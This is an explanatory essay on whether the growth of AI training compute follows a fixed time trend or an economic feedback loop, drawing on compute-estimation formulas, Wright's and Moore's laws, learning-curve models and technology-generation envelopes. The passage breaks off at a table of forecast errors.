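# Is the Growth of AI Training Compute Driven by Economic Feedback or by a Fixed Trend?

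## Training compute and the two explanations of its growth

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. For frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, training compute has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Forecasters often extend that growth into the future, but they disagree about why it happened. One explanation is that compute follows a fixed trend over time. The other is that an economic loop drives the growth, in which better AI brings in more money and the money buys more compute. The two explanations are hard to tell apart while the money keeps growing at its old pace, but they imply different growth in compute if the money starts growing faster or runs out.

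### Counting the operations

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the network and changes the parameters slightly to improve the output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. The compute needed for a training run depends mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and how often the developer reuses the data.

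Developers seldom publish the total, so outsiders estimate it, and they have two ways of doing so. The first is to count operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hence the standard approximation:

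training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models activate only a part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count.

The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved × duration

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, illustrates both ways of estimating training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses the simple formula to put the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A finer calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives a slightly higher figure, 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieved 40%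 of that peak, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is plausible, since large runs usually last two to four months.

The 40% is a safe assumption. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the most widely used database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. The errors are much larger when developers disclose less. Epoch puts the uncertainty at a factor of 3 either way for its most confident entries and about 31 for its speculative ones, which include GPT-4 because its figure rests on secondhand reports. When compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error moves a model by about eight months along the trend line. That makes it harder to rank two rival models but has little effect on a slope fitted over many models and several years. A bias that grew over time, for instance because developers became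 steadily more secretive, would distort the slope more.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations that go into the final version of a model. This excludes abandoned runs, experiments, and the compute that later serves customers. A developer could therefore double its stock of chips and still train its next flagship model with no more compute than the last, if it used the new chips for research or to serve customers.

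Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6× a year.

### Spending times computation per dollar

A training run costs money, and each dollar buys a certain amount of computation. So, by definition:

training compute = money spent on the run × computation obtained per dollar

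The first factor is the cost of the computing time the run uses. This is much smaller than the developer's total spending on chips and buildings, which will also be used for other runs and purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of computing resources for a current frontier run at about $500 million. The second factor is the price-performance the developer actually gets from the hardware, taking idle time into account.

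Training compute is spending multiplied by computation per dollar, so the growth factors of the two also multiply. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a run and gets 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, it spends three times as much, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation. The new run uses 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times the compute of the old one. At the same rates, compute would grow about 20-fold over two years and more than 1,800-fold over five. Over those five years, it would grow less than eightfold from better hardware alone and 243-fold from extra spending alone.

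These round numbers are close to the real ones. Epoch's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2× a year, close to the growth in compute that Epoch measures directly, though the figures cover slightly different periods. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), used the same identity to calculate the training costs of 124 systems by dividing compute by price-performance.

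The identity holds whatever causes the growth, so it cannot settle which explanation is right. It does show that an explanation has to cover why spending triples every year as well as why chips improve, which is the smaller factor.

### A trend in time or a loop through money

The fixed-trend view, stated precisely, is that training compute follows an exogenous trend, meaning that its growth rate depends only on time. If the rate is 5× a year, it stays at 5× regardless of AI revenue or investor sentiment. The economic-feedback view is that the growth rate results from a feedback loop and changes when spending or demand changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which greater AI capability raises economic output, and higher output finances more compute, which raises capability again. "Output" in that model can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue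 of a single AI company.

Training compute cannot follow a trend that is independent of spending, because spending is one of the two factors in the identity. If developers halve their budgets, training compute falls by half unless hardware makes up the difference at once. Applied to training compute, the first view, an exogenous trend, must therefore mean that budgets follow a fixed schedule regardless of what AI earns, and that price-performance follows its own schedule regardless of how many chips the industry sells. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, chips might improve on a fixed schedule while budgets follow revenue.

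If AI revenue stayed flat for several years and training compute still rose fivefold a year, that would be strong evidence against the feedback view, while a slowdown in compute growth would be strong evidence against the exogenous trend. A brief dip in revenue with no visible effect on compute would prove very little, because orders already placed keep arriving after sentiment changes, and Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

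The feedback explanation also requires that the results of earlier spending bring in later spending. This is a stronger claim than that money matters, which is certain given the identity. If a government paid for ever larger training runs for military reasons, regardless of what the models earned, spending would drive the growth without economic feedback in the sense used here. Investors are a harder case because they pay before revenue arrives, based on what they expect capability to earn. The loop then runs through their expectations for as long as these last.

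*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates how fast a profit-maximising developer would increase its training compute, given the observed gains in hardware and algorithms. Under most assumptions about demand, this rate is slower than the actual growth of 5× a year. The two match only near one end of the model's range, where the price buyers will pay rises with quality with only slightly diminishing returns. This result is evidence against the simplest economic explanation, in which each developer spends whatever maximises its current profit. It does little to support a fixed trend, because developers who race each other or bet on distant profits would also exceed the profit-maximising rate.

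### Moore's law, Wright's law and elasticity

The same disagreement is much older than AI, and its classic form concerns the cost of manufactured goods. Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for any technology's exponential improvement over time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) explain that this general version, taken literally, implies that progress is inexorable and depends on time instead of on things people control, such as research budgets.

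Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number ever built instead of to time. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, found in 1936 that the cost of making aircraft fell by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time that total doubled. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the learning rate for solar panels at about 20%. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 after the first thousand units would cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand. Each further 20% cut takes twice as many new panels as the one before. Under Wright's law, the cost doesn't fall if nobody buys panels, however many years pass.

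Our World in Data describes the loop this makes possible, in which production lowers the price, the lower price makes the product worth buying for new uses, and the new demand leads to more production. It also notes that the causation might run the other way, with production growing only because costs had already fallen for some other reason.

Both laws are about cost, so for AI they bear directly on computation per dollar and only indirectly on spending. The link between the two depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose the price of computation falls by 10%. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5 (ignoring the minus sign, as is customary), buyers purchase about 17% more computation and their total spending rises by about 5%. If the elasticity is 0.5, they purchase only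 about 5% more, and their total spending falls by about 5%. Any explanation based on economic feedback depends on this elasticity and is incomplete without it.

### Cause, interruption and forecast

The serious version of the fixed-trend view is a claim about prediction. Computing has improved steadily for decades, through recessions and changes of technology, so the date may predict future compute better than any theory of what drives the growth. Hardly anyone believes that physics requires compute to grow fivefold every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the trend in this predictive way. It treats constant growth in research compute as a stylised fact, a regularity that a model assumes without explaining, and then examines how a slowdown would affect AI progress, which allows for the possibility that the trend will break.

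The dispute contains at least three questions: what caused the growth so far, what would interrupt it, and which method forecasts it best. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

Whatever ends the growth of training compute may differ from what caused it, so even a reasonable warning about what could slow it is not evidence of what drove it. Epoch AI attributes the recent expansion of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to their rapid growth in revenue and funding, which let them add capacity faster than the world as a whole. But a company cannot keep increasing its share of the world's chips forever. Once the leading developers hold most of the supply, their growth depends far more on how fast the industry can make chips, and money might no longer be the main limit, even if it drove the earlier growth. A shortage of money could also slow growth. The *International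 AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if investments do not generate revenue, companies may sharply reduce them and the 5× annual growth would slow substantially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise makes continued exponential growth conditional on revenue rising fast enough to justify the expense.

A correct causal theory can forecast badly, because the forecaster must first predict the causes. Wright's law requires a forecast of production, and predicting training compute from revenue requires a forecast of revenue, which may be harder to obtain than a straight line through the compute data. A method with no causal content can also forecast very well. If production grows at a constant exponential rate, so does total past production, and a cost that depends on total past production will fall along a smooth curve over time, so a forecaster who knows only the date will do about as well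 as one who knows the mechanism.

Nagy and colleagues point out that if the growth of solar production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster than before under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. Their data could not separate the two laws because they included too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth. Training compute poses the same difficulty, because a long run of steady growth fits both explanations.

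## How falling cost, demand and production can drive one another

By the early 1960s, economists were already debating whether technological progress follows a trend in time or a feedback loop. In the growth models that Robert Solow and others built in the 1950s, technology improved as a function of time alone, as under Moore's law. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1962 that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and give policymakers nothing to act on. As Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow wanted to explain progress by experience and was struck by Wright's finding that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N^(−1/3).

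Wright's curve relates cost to production but does not show what determines production. Adding a demand curve completes the feedback loop and gives an equation simple enough to solve by hand. At ordinary parameter values, though, the loop alone does not produce exponential growth.

### Closing the loop

Let Q be cumulative production, the number of units ever made, and c the cost of making one more. Wright's law is then

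c = aQ^(−b)

where a is a constant that sets the level of cost and b is the experience exponent. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b), the definition in *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b = 0.32.

For the demand side, suppose that the price equals the cost, or exceeds it by a fixed percentage. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. Purchases per year are

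q = kc^(−e)

where k covers everything else that affects demand, such as incomes and population. If manufacturers make exactly what buyers purchase, q is also the rate at which Q grows. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dQ/dt = KQ^m, with m = be and K = ka^(−e)

The exponent m is the loop strength. When cumulative production rises by 1%, cost falls by b%, which raises yearly production by b × e%, so m = b × e. If m is 0.5, 1% more cumulative production raises yearly production by only 0.5%. Yearly production then grows more slowly than cumulative production, and its percentage growth rate falls. Constant percentage growth requires both to grow at the same rate, which happens only when m = 1.

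### Three kinds of growth

When m is below 1, the solution is

Q^(1−m) = Q₀^(1−m) + (1 − m)Kt

where Q₀ is cumulative production at the start. After a long time, Q grows roughly as t^(1/(1−m)), which for m = 0.5 is the square of time. This is power-law growth. It never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling towards zero.

When m equals 1, Q = Q₀ exp(Kt), an ordinary exponential with growth rate K.

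When m is above 1, the percentage growth rate of Q keeps rising, and Q reaches infinity in a finite time. If the initial growth rate is g₀ per year, this takes 1/((m − 1)g₀) years. With initial growth of 10% a year, it takes 20 years if m = 1.5 and 100 years if m = 1.1.

The table compares three loops that all start with cumulative production growing at 10% a year. Growth rates in the table and the examples that follow are continuously compounded.

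| Loop strength | Growth rate after 10 years | Growth rate after 19 years | Cumulative production after 19 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 5.1% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 200% | 400 |

Production cannot become infinite, so the last row shows only that some assumption of the model must fail before year 20. Growth is exponential, as in the middle row, only if b × e is exactly 1. There is no obvious reason why it should be, since the learning rate depends on engineering and the elasticity depends on buyers.

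With a 20% learning rate, the loop alone produces exponential growth only if the elasticity e is about 3.1, meaning that a 10% price cut raises purchases by 39%. The required elasticity would be 1.9 with a learning rate of 30%, and 6.6 with a rate of 10%. These values are much higher than the threshold of 1 that people usually have in mind when they say that a feedback loop needs elastic demand. With a 20% learning rate and an elasticity between 1 and 3.1, every price cut raises total spending, but production still grows at a slowing rate.

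### Growth from outside the loop

Most products also gain buyers for reasons unrelated to their own cost. Incomes rise, or governments offer subsidies. Suppose that such outside causes make k grow at a rate g, so that demand would rise by g a year even at a constant price. Let r be the steady growth rate of production. Cumulative production grows at r too, so cost falls at b × r a year, and this adds e × b × r to the growth of demand. Hence

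r = g + mr, which gives r = g/(1 − m)

With a 20% learning rate, an elasticity of 1.5 and outside growth of 10% a year, the loop strength is 0.48, production grows by about 19% a year and cost falls by about 6% a year. The outside growth of 10% lowers cost enough to add another 4.8% to growth, which lowers cost further and adds another 2.3%, and so on until the total approaches 19%.

The feedback in this example nearly doubles the growth but isn't its source. If g were zero, r would also be zero, and production would only follow the fading power law. Observing that lower cost raises demand and that production lowers cost is therefore not enough to explain why growth continues. The explanation also requires finding g or showing that m is at least 1.

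The end of outside growth may take a long time to show. If g fell from 10% to zero overnight, cumulative production in the example would still be growing at almost 10% after ten years and over 6% after twenty. Fast growth today is therefore compatible with outside growth having stopped some years ago.

The amplification also becomes very sensitive to the loop strength, m, as m approaches 1. A loop strength of 0.8 multiplies outside growth by 5, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Estimates of elasticities are rarely precise enough to tell these two values apart, so in this range the formula is unreliable for forecasting growth, even if it is sound as an explanation.

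Outside growth can also enter through cost. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, uses an equation from the economist William Nordhaus that combines Wright's law with a trend in time:

c = aQ^(−b) exp(−ht)

Here h is the yearly fall in cost that would happen without any production, for instance because of discoveries in other industries. Steady production growth becomes (g + eh)/(1 − m). Nordhaus's typical estimate of h from US data is about 1% a year, according to Pueyo. Adding that to the example raises production growth from 19% to 22% a year and the yearly fall in cost from 6% to 8%. The two explanations can therefore both hold. A modest trend over time can sustain a feedback loop that would otherwise fade, and the loop makes the trend look larger than it is.

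### Why a loop can look like a trend in time

When cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law turns into Moore's law. Putting Q = Q₀ exp(rt) into the cost equation gives

c = aQ₀^(−b) exp(−brt)

so cost falls at the constant rate b × r. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In the example above, 0.32 × 19% is about 6% a year. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, accordingly expect spacecraft technology to improve exponentially once a commercial industry is producing it in growing volume.

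If growth in outside demand then slowed from 10% to 5% a year, production would eventually grow at under 10% a year and cost would fall by about 3% a year, but extrapolating the old cost trend would still give a 6% annual fall.

Changes of this kind have to be large or long before they noticeably affect costs, because cumulative production adds up all past output and so smooths out short-term changes. In the example, a year at half the normal output would leave cost only about 3% above its trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extends Sahal's result to data with random shocks. If experience grows at a constant rate, the two laws have identical expected forecast errors. Wright's law can do better only if the growth of experience fluctuates a great deal, and in the paper's data on 51 products and technologies, experience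 mostly followed a fairly smooth exponential.

A worse problem is that the same curve can appear when production has no effect on cost. Matt Clancy's newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* gives an example in which cost falls by 20% every two years for unrelated reasons, and buyers respond so strongly that cumulative output doubles in the same period. Cost then falls by 20% with every doubling of output, just as it would in an industry with a 20% learning rate, but a government that paid for extra production would not lower the cost. The example requires an elasticity of demand of 3.1, the same value at which a real 20% learning curve would sustain exponential growth, because in both cases a 20% fall in price must accompany a doubling of output.

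When production and a trend in time both lower cost, the estimated learning rate is biased. Suppose the true learning rate is 20%, the elasticity 1.5, outside demand growth 10% a year and the trend in time 3% a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production would then suggest a learning rate of about 26%. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned of major problems with using learning curves in climate and energy models. Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni (2015), in *Bending the learning curve*, count the assumption that cost has no effect on demand among the most problematic in the standard estimates. That assumption is false in a feedback loop, and the stronger the loop, the less an ordinary learning curve reveals about how much of the cost reduction production caused. Wartime orders offer one way to separate the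 two causes because they depended little on price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) used them to attribute cost reductions about equally to experience and to a trend in time.

### Why cost might follow a power law

So far b has been a number taken from data. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) tries to derive it from the structure of a product. The paper treats a technology as a set of components, which may be parts or production steps, each with its own cost. One step might be moving a box across a room, done at first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it.

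Progress in the model is blind trial and error. Each attempt picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and for everything that depends on it. The change stays only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones.

With a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random draw has a one in ten chance of improving on a cost of 0.1, and an improvement halves the cost on average. At 0.05, the chance is one in twenty. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

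Dependence between components makes improvement harder, because several random draws have to come out well together. If each change affects three components, halving the cost makes the next success eight times rarer. In general the exponent is

b = 1/(γd)

where d is the number of components that each change affects, including the one picked, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. When γd = 3, the exponent is 1/3 and cost falls by about 20% per doubling, which is a common figure in real data and matches Wright's exponent for airframes. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove much. Engineers can read d off a chart of which parts affect which, but the model leaves γ free, so it could accommodate other learning rates just as well.

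In real designs, some components have more dependents than others, and the component that is slowest to improve sets the long-run pace. McNerney and colleagues call the resulting value of d the design complexity. If one such component dominates the cost, the cost stagnates for long periods and then drops suddenly. If several equally slow components share the cost, their separate jumps average out and the curve is smooth. Smooth progress can thus come from pure chance spread over enough components, though people often take it as a sign of an underlying law of time.

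By the formula, the strength of the loop is e/(γd), where e is the elasticity of demand. The loop alone produces exponential growth only if e equals γd, so buyers must respond more strongly to price when the product is more intricate.

The feedback loop requires production to lower cost, but the derivation doesn't establish that link. It relates cost to the number of attempts, and it yields Wright's law only if attempts rise in proportion to production, which McNerney and colleagues assume. Cost would fall along the same curve if engineers made the same attempts in a laboratory while the factory produced nothing. The curve also need not be a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) models learners who meet varying situations, master some of them and may later forget them. Depending on the assumptions about the learner and its environment, the model produces an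 exponential, a logistic curve or a power law.

### Whether demand can keep pace

The loop equation uses the same elasticity at every price, which implies that buyers respond to the tenth price cut of 10% as strongly as to the first, however much of the product they already own. This is hard to believe for many goods. Someone whose files fill a tenth of a disk gains little from a disk ten times as large, and cheaper disks do not by themselves create more files. Better cameras or faster processors might, but then growth in storage depends on several technologies advancing together, and a stall in one can hold back the others.

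A related doubt is whether each reduction in cost will bring in enough new buyers to pay for the research behind it. Suppose a device costs $200 to make and a thousand hospitals would pay $2,000 for it. Halving the cost would save the maker $100,000 on those sales, which may not cover the research. If another 50,000 small firms would pay $150 each, the same reduction would also add $2.5 million in profit, provided the maker can go on charging the hospitals more. Millions of households that would pay only $5 add nothing to the incentive for this step. Each reduction therefore needs a new and larger group of buyers willing to pay a price between the old cost and the new one. A demand curve with constant elasticity has such a group at every price, but in a real market the next large group may be willing to pay so little that no single investment will lower the cost far enough to reach it.

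The most common reply is that people find new uses for whatever becomes cheap. Households may have all the storage they want, but firms that keep other people's files and cities that archive surveillance video would buy far more if it cost less. Elasticities estimated from existing uses are therefore likely to be too low in the long run, but this gives little reason to expect elasticity to stay constant, let alone near 3, as the price falls a thousandfold.

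Another reply is that demand for a particular technology may flag, but that this doesn't matter for long. The money goes into other research, the economy keeps growing, and later progress in the neglected field becomes cheaper. Suppose research spending grows by 7% a year and computing's share of it halves for ten years before recovering. If progress depends on cumulative research, a goal that was thirty years away arrives less than a year late. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a temporary loss of interest need not matter much. But the delay is short because the whole economy keeps growing, which is the outside growth g in the loop equation, so anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that the technology's own feedback keeps it growing.

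Some explanations of exponential progress don't require demand to rise in step. The cost of sequencing DNA, for example, is roughly a product of several factors, such as the number of times each stretch must be read and the time each reading takes. Each time engineers halve one factor, they halve the total cost, and they can keep doing this with similar effort at each step as long as there are factors left to halve.

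### Delays, research and the floor under costs

The loop equation also assumes instant reactions, but buyers need time to respond to a lower price and factories need time to expand. If outside growth drives a loop with m below 1, a constant delay doesn't change the steady growth rate of g/(1 − m), but production takes longer to reach that rate. At m = 1, a delay lowers the growth rate. A loop that would grow at 10% a year with instant reactions grows at about 8.4% when demand responds to the cost of two years earlier, and at 7% when the lag is five years. When m is above 1, growth still accelerates, but any fixed delay prevents the blow-up, so production remains finite at every date.

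The assumption that learning comes from output matters more. Arrow's evidence included the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per man-hour rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without significant new investment. Better machines can hardly explain this, but such steady improvement fits a trend in time as easily as one in experience. *Wright meets Markowitz* notes that Arrow himself measured experience by cumulative investment, while most later work has used production. Lafond and colleagues list other possible sources of learning, including research spending, which firms may increase because past sales lead them to expect more sales.

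The loop has a different strength if cost falls with cumulative research instead of cumulative production, and the firm spends a fixed share of its revenue on research. Revenue is price times quantity, so a 1% price cut raises it by only about e − 1 per cent. The loop strength is then b(e − 1), where b is now the exponent for research. With the same exponent of 0.32 and an elasticity of 1.5, the strength is 0.16 instead of 0.48. Outside growth of 10% then makes revenue and research spending grow at about 12% a year, so cost falls at about 4% instead of 6%, and production grows at about 16% instead of 19%. The elasticity that would make the loop exponential rises from 3.1 to 4.1. If the elasticity is below 1, lower prices reduce revenue and therefore the research budget. These results assume that research makes an unchanged product cheaper; if it improves the product, the firm may be able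 to keep the price up.

Economies of scale could also explain falling costs, since a large factory may produce more cheaply than a small one even if nobody learns anything. While production grows exponentially, yearly and cumulative output rise in proportion, so researchers can't separate the effects of scale and learning from the data. The two effects differ when production falls. Losing scale raises costs again, but under Wright's law past cost reductions are permanent because cumulative production can only increase. Some people have defended investment bubbles on this ground. Investors lost a great deal of money on internet infrastructure in 1998–2001, but the cheaper technology they paid for remained. This defence is incomplete, since the same money might have bought more valuable progress elsewhere.

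Finally, a power law lets cost fall towards zero, and no physical process can do that. Pueyo adds a floor to the equation:

c = f + aQ^(−b) exp(−ht)

where f is a cost that no amount of learning can remove. The argument for the floor is thermodynamic: every production process uses up some energy. For cost in money, the floor might instead be the price of a raw material. While cost is many times higher than f, the floor makes no visible difference, so decades of good fit to a plain power law say little about where it lies.

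The floor f weakens the loop well before cost reaches it, because learning reduces only the part of the cost above f. When f is half of the current cost, a doubling of production that cuts the part above f by 20% lowers the total cost by only 10%. In the earlier example, this reduces the loop strength from 0.48 to 0.24 and production growth from 19% a year to about 13%. As cost approaches f, the loop strength falls to zero and production grows only as fast as outside demand. A new process with a lower floor can restore the loop, although its first units may cost more than those of the mature process.

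## How successive technology generations add up to one curve

When a technology reaches its cost floor, another can replace it. Computing moved from electromechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and computing power per dollar kept rising through every change. An envelope curve traces the best performance available at each date, whichever technology provides it. The curve can rise for a century even if each technology levels off within twenty years. This helps explain how an exponential trend can last so long, but not why new technologies keep arriving in time to sustain it.

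### The S-curve of a single technology

Forecasters often describe a single technology by the logistic function, which starts slowly, accelerates and levels off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, write it as

L(t) = a₀ + A/(1 + exp(−(t − M)/W))

Here L is performance at time t and a₀ is the level at the start. A is the total gain from the technology, so the ceiling is a₀ + A. M is the midpoint, when half of that gain has been achieved and the yearly gain is largest. W, in years, sets the pace. The climb from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about 4.4 × W, or nearly nine years if W is two.

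The yearly gain peaks at the midpoint, when percentage growth is already falling. If a₀ is zero, percentage growth is highest at the very beginning and has halved by the midpoint.

A technology's ceiling is very hard to estimate early on. At 5% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 5% below an exponential with the same early growth. Ordinary measurement errors can hide a gap of that size, so the early data are compatible with almost any ceiling.

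### The arithmetic of an envelope

Suppose that each generation's ceiling is 10 times the previous one and that a new generation arrives every five years. The envelope then rises tenfold every five years, or 58% a year (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58). If the interval stretches to ten years, growth falls to 26% a year and the doubling time rises from 18 months to three years. In general, with a ceiling ratio R and an interval of T years, the envelope grows by a factor of R^(1/T) a year.

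The combined curve looks smoother than it is. With logistic generations that have W = 1 year, midpoints five years apart and ceilings that rise tenfold each generation, the best available performance more than doubles in the year after a new generation takes the lead, but grows by only about 10% in the last year before the next one takes over. Yet performance never exceeds the trend line through the handover points by more than a factor of about 1.9, which is less than 3% of the height of a logarithmic chart covering fifty years and a ten-billion-fold improvement.

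Even a long stall lowers average growth only slightly. If one of ten generations arrived five years late, growth over the whole period would average 52% a year instead of 58%, although anyone who needed better technology during the stall would have gone without it.

A straight envelope also doesn't require a mechanism that keeps the generations on schedule. If each interval were randomly either three or seven years, ten generations would take about 50 years, give or take six, and average growth would usually be between 50% and 70% a year. But the average interval and the average ratio of ceilings must stay roughly constant for decades. This constancy needs explaining, because one would expect each generation to be harder to develop than the last.

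### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known explanation comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that each broad approach to a problem, which he calls a paradigm, improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm in computing and expected them to reach their limit by 2019.

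His evidence is a chart of speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, sets out the mathematics. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. If V is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to V because computers help to design better computers, both grow exponentially. To get acceleration, the appendix adds spending on computation, N:

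dW/dt = c₂NV, with N = c₃exp(c₄t)

W then grows as the exponential of an exponential, with a growth rate that itself rises at the rate c₄.

Kurzweil describes an economic loop in which more cost-effective computing attracts more resources, but in the equations spending depends only on the date. The acceleration therefore comes from an exogenous trend in budgets, which the model does not explain.

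The assumed trend doesn't fit his data either. Kurzweil gives a formula for the twentieth-century machines:

speed per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In this formula the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, so under the model spending on computation should also have risen by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold over the century. The appendix puts such spending at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which would imply roughly $300 billion a year in 1900, far more than was actually spent on calculating machines then. If spending grew much faster than 1.2% a year, each unit of computing must have yielded less and less new knowledge, and the model leaves out such diminishing returns.

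If spending depended on V instead of the date, the feedback loop would be complete, but under these equations W would then reach infinity in a finite time, as production does when the loop strength exceeds 1. The appendix sets such growth laws aside in favor of a slower-growing formula that produces a double exponential, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine and the data look like a double exponential. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a curve, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism behind it.

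The equations also have no term for paradigms, so they cannot predict when the next one will arrive. The part of the law about new paradigms is based on the observation that one paradigm has replaced another at least four times in the history of computing.

### Generations as investments

Economic accounts start from what buyers and manufacturers gain by switching. Kaldasch (2014), in *Evolutionary Model of Moore’s Law*, treats generations of DRAM, the main memory chips in computers, as competitors for market share. Each generation costs less per unit than the one before, so makers can sell it for less and its sales grow faster. If the sales of the new generation grow faster by d a year, its market share when only two generations compete is

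share = 1/(1 + exp(−d(t − M)))

where M is now the date at which the two have equal shares. This is a logistic curve again, though it now describes replacement in the market instead of technical performance. Kaldasch compares it with the shares of different sizes of wafer, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, between 1990 and 2001. Twelve-inch wafers yield 125% more chips than eight-inch ones and cost about 20% less per chip, and the larger sizes displaced the smaller roughly as the equation predicts.

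Kaldasch then derives Moore's law from the shrinking of the smallest feature that manufacturers can print on a chip:

f(t) = f₀exp(−at) + f*

The fitted values are f₀ = 8,100 nanometres, a = 0.16 a year and a limit f* of about 10 nanometres, the shortest wavelength of ultraviolet light. The transistor count is proportional to feature size to the power −2.6. While features are much larger than the limit, the count therefore grows by about 52% a year and doubles every 20 months. After about 42 years, features are twice the limit and the growth rate has halved.

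The derivation explains less than it seems to, because the value of *a* comes from the data. In the model, average feature size shrinks only while generations with different feature sizes compete in the market, so new generations have to keep arriving. Kaldasch assumes that they do and explains only why buyers adopt them.

John Norton and Frank Bass had modelled demand across generations in 1987. For two generations,

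sales of the old = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)
sales of the new = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

F₁ and F₂ are S-curves that rise from 0 to 1 after each launch, m₁ is the market for the old generation, and m₂ is the extra market only the new one can reach. The two lines add up to m₁F₁ + m₂F₂, a sum of S-curves, so total sales keep growing only if each generation opens up new uses. The same condition applies to a single technology as its price falls. The launch dates are inputs here too.

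In 2005, Ana Aizcorbe and Samuel Kortum applied a vintage model to the semiconductor industry. In vintage models, equipment embodies the technology of the year a firm bought it. Firms buy the newest equipment if they expect its lifetime earnings to cover the price, and they run old equipment until its revenue no longer covers the running costs. Expected sales determine how much firms invest in a generation of equipment and how long they keep using it. Modelers usually take the improvement from one vintage to the next as given.

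Expected sales can also set the interval between generations if generations are expensive to develop. Suppose an industry sells $10 billion of chips a year and spends a tenth of that on developing the next generation, which costs $5 billion. Development then takes five years. Suppose the generation after that costs twice as much. If sales have also doubled, the interval is still five years. If sales are flat, it is ten years, and if each generation's ceiling is ten times the previous one, the growth of the envelope drops from 58% to 26% a year. If the cost doubles again while sales stay flat, growth drops to 12%. On this account, progress is steady only while sales grow as fast as the cost of a generation.

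When a technology stalls, Kurzweil expects the stall itself to bring about a successor, while on the economic account a successor comes only if enough buyers would pay for it.

### Do single technologies follow S-curves?

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested these shapes on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, displays and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the performance of the best commercial product on one measure, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They held back the last five years of data, fitted several models to the rest and compared the models' forecasts for those five years.

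In their own model, performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, rather than following a smooth curve. The model estimates the size of the jumps and the time between them. The table gives the median forecast error for models that used only past performance.

| Model | Median error (log scale) |
|---|---|
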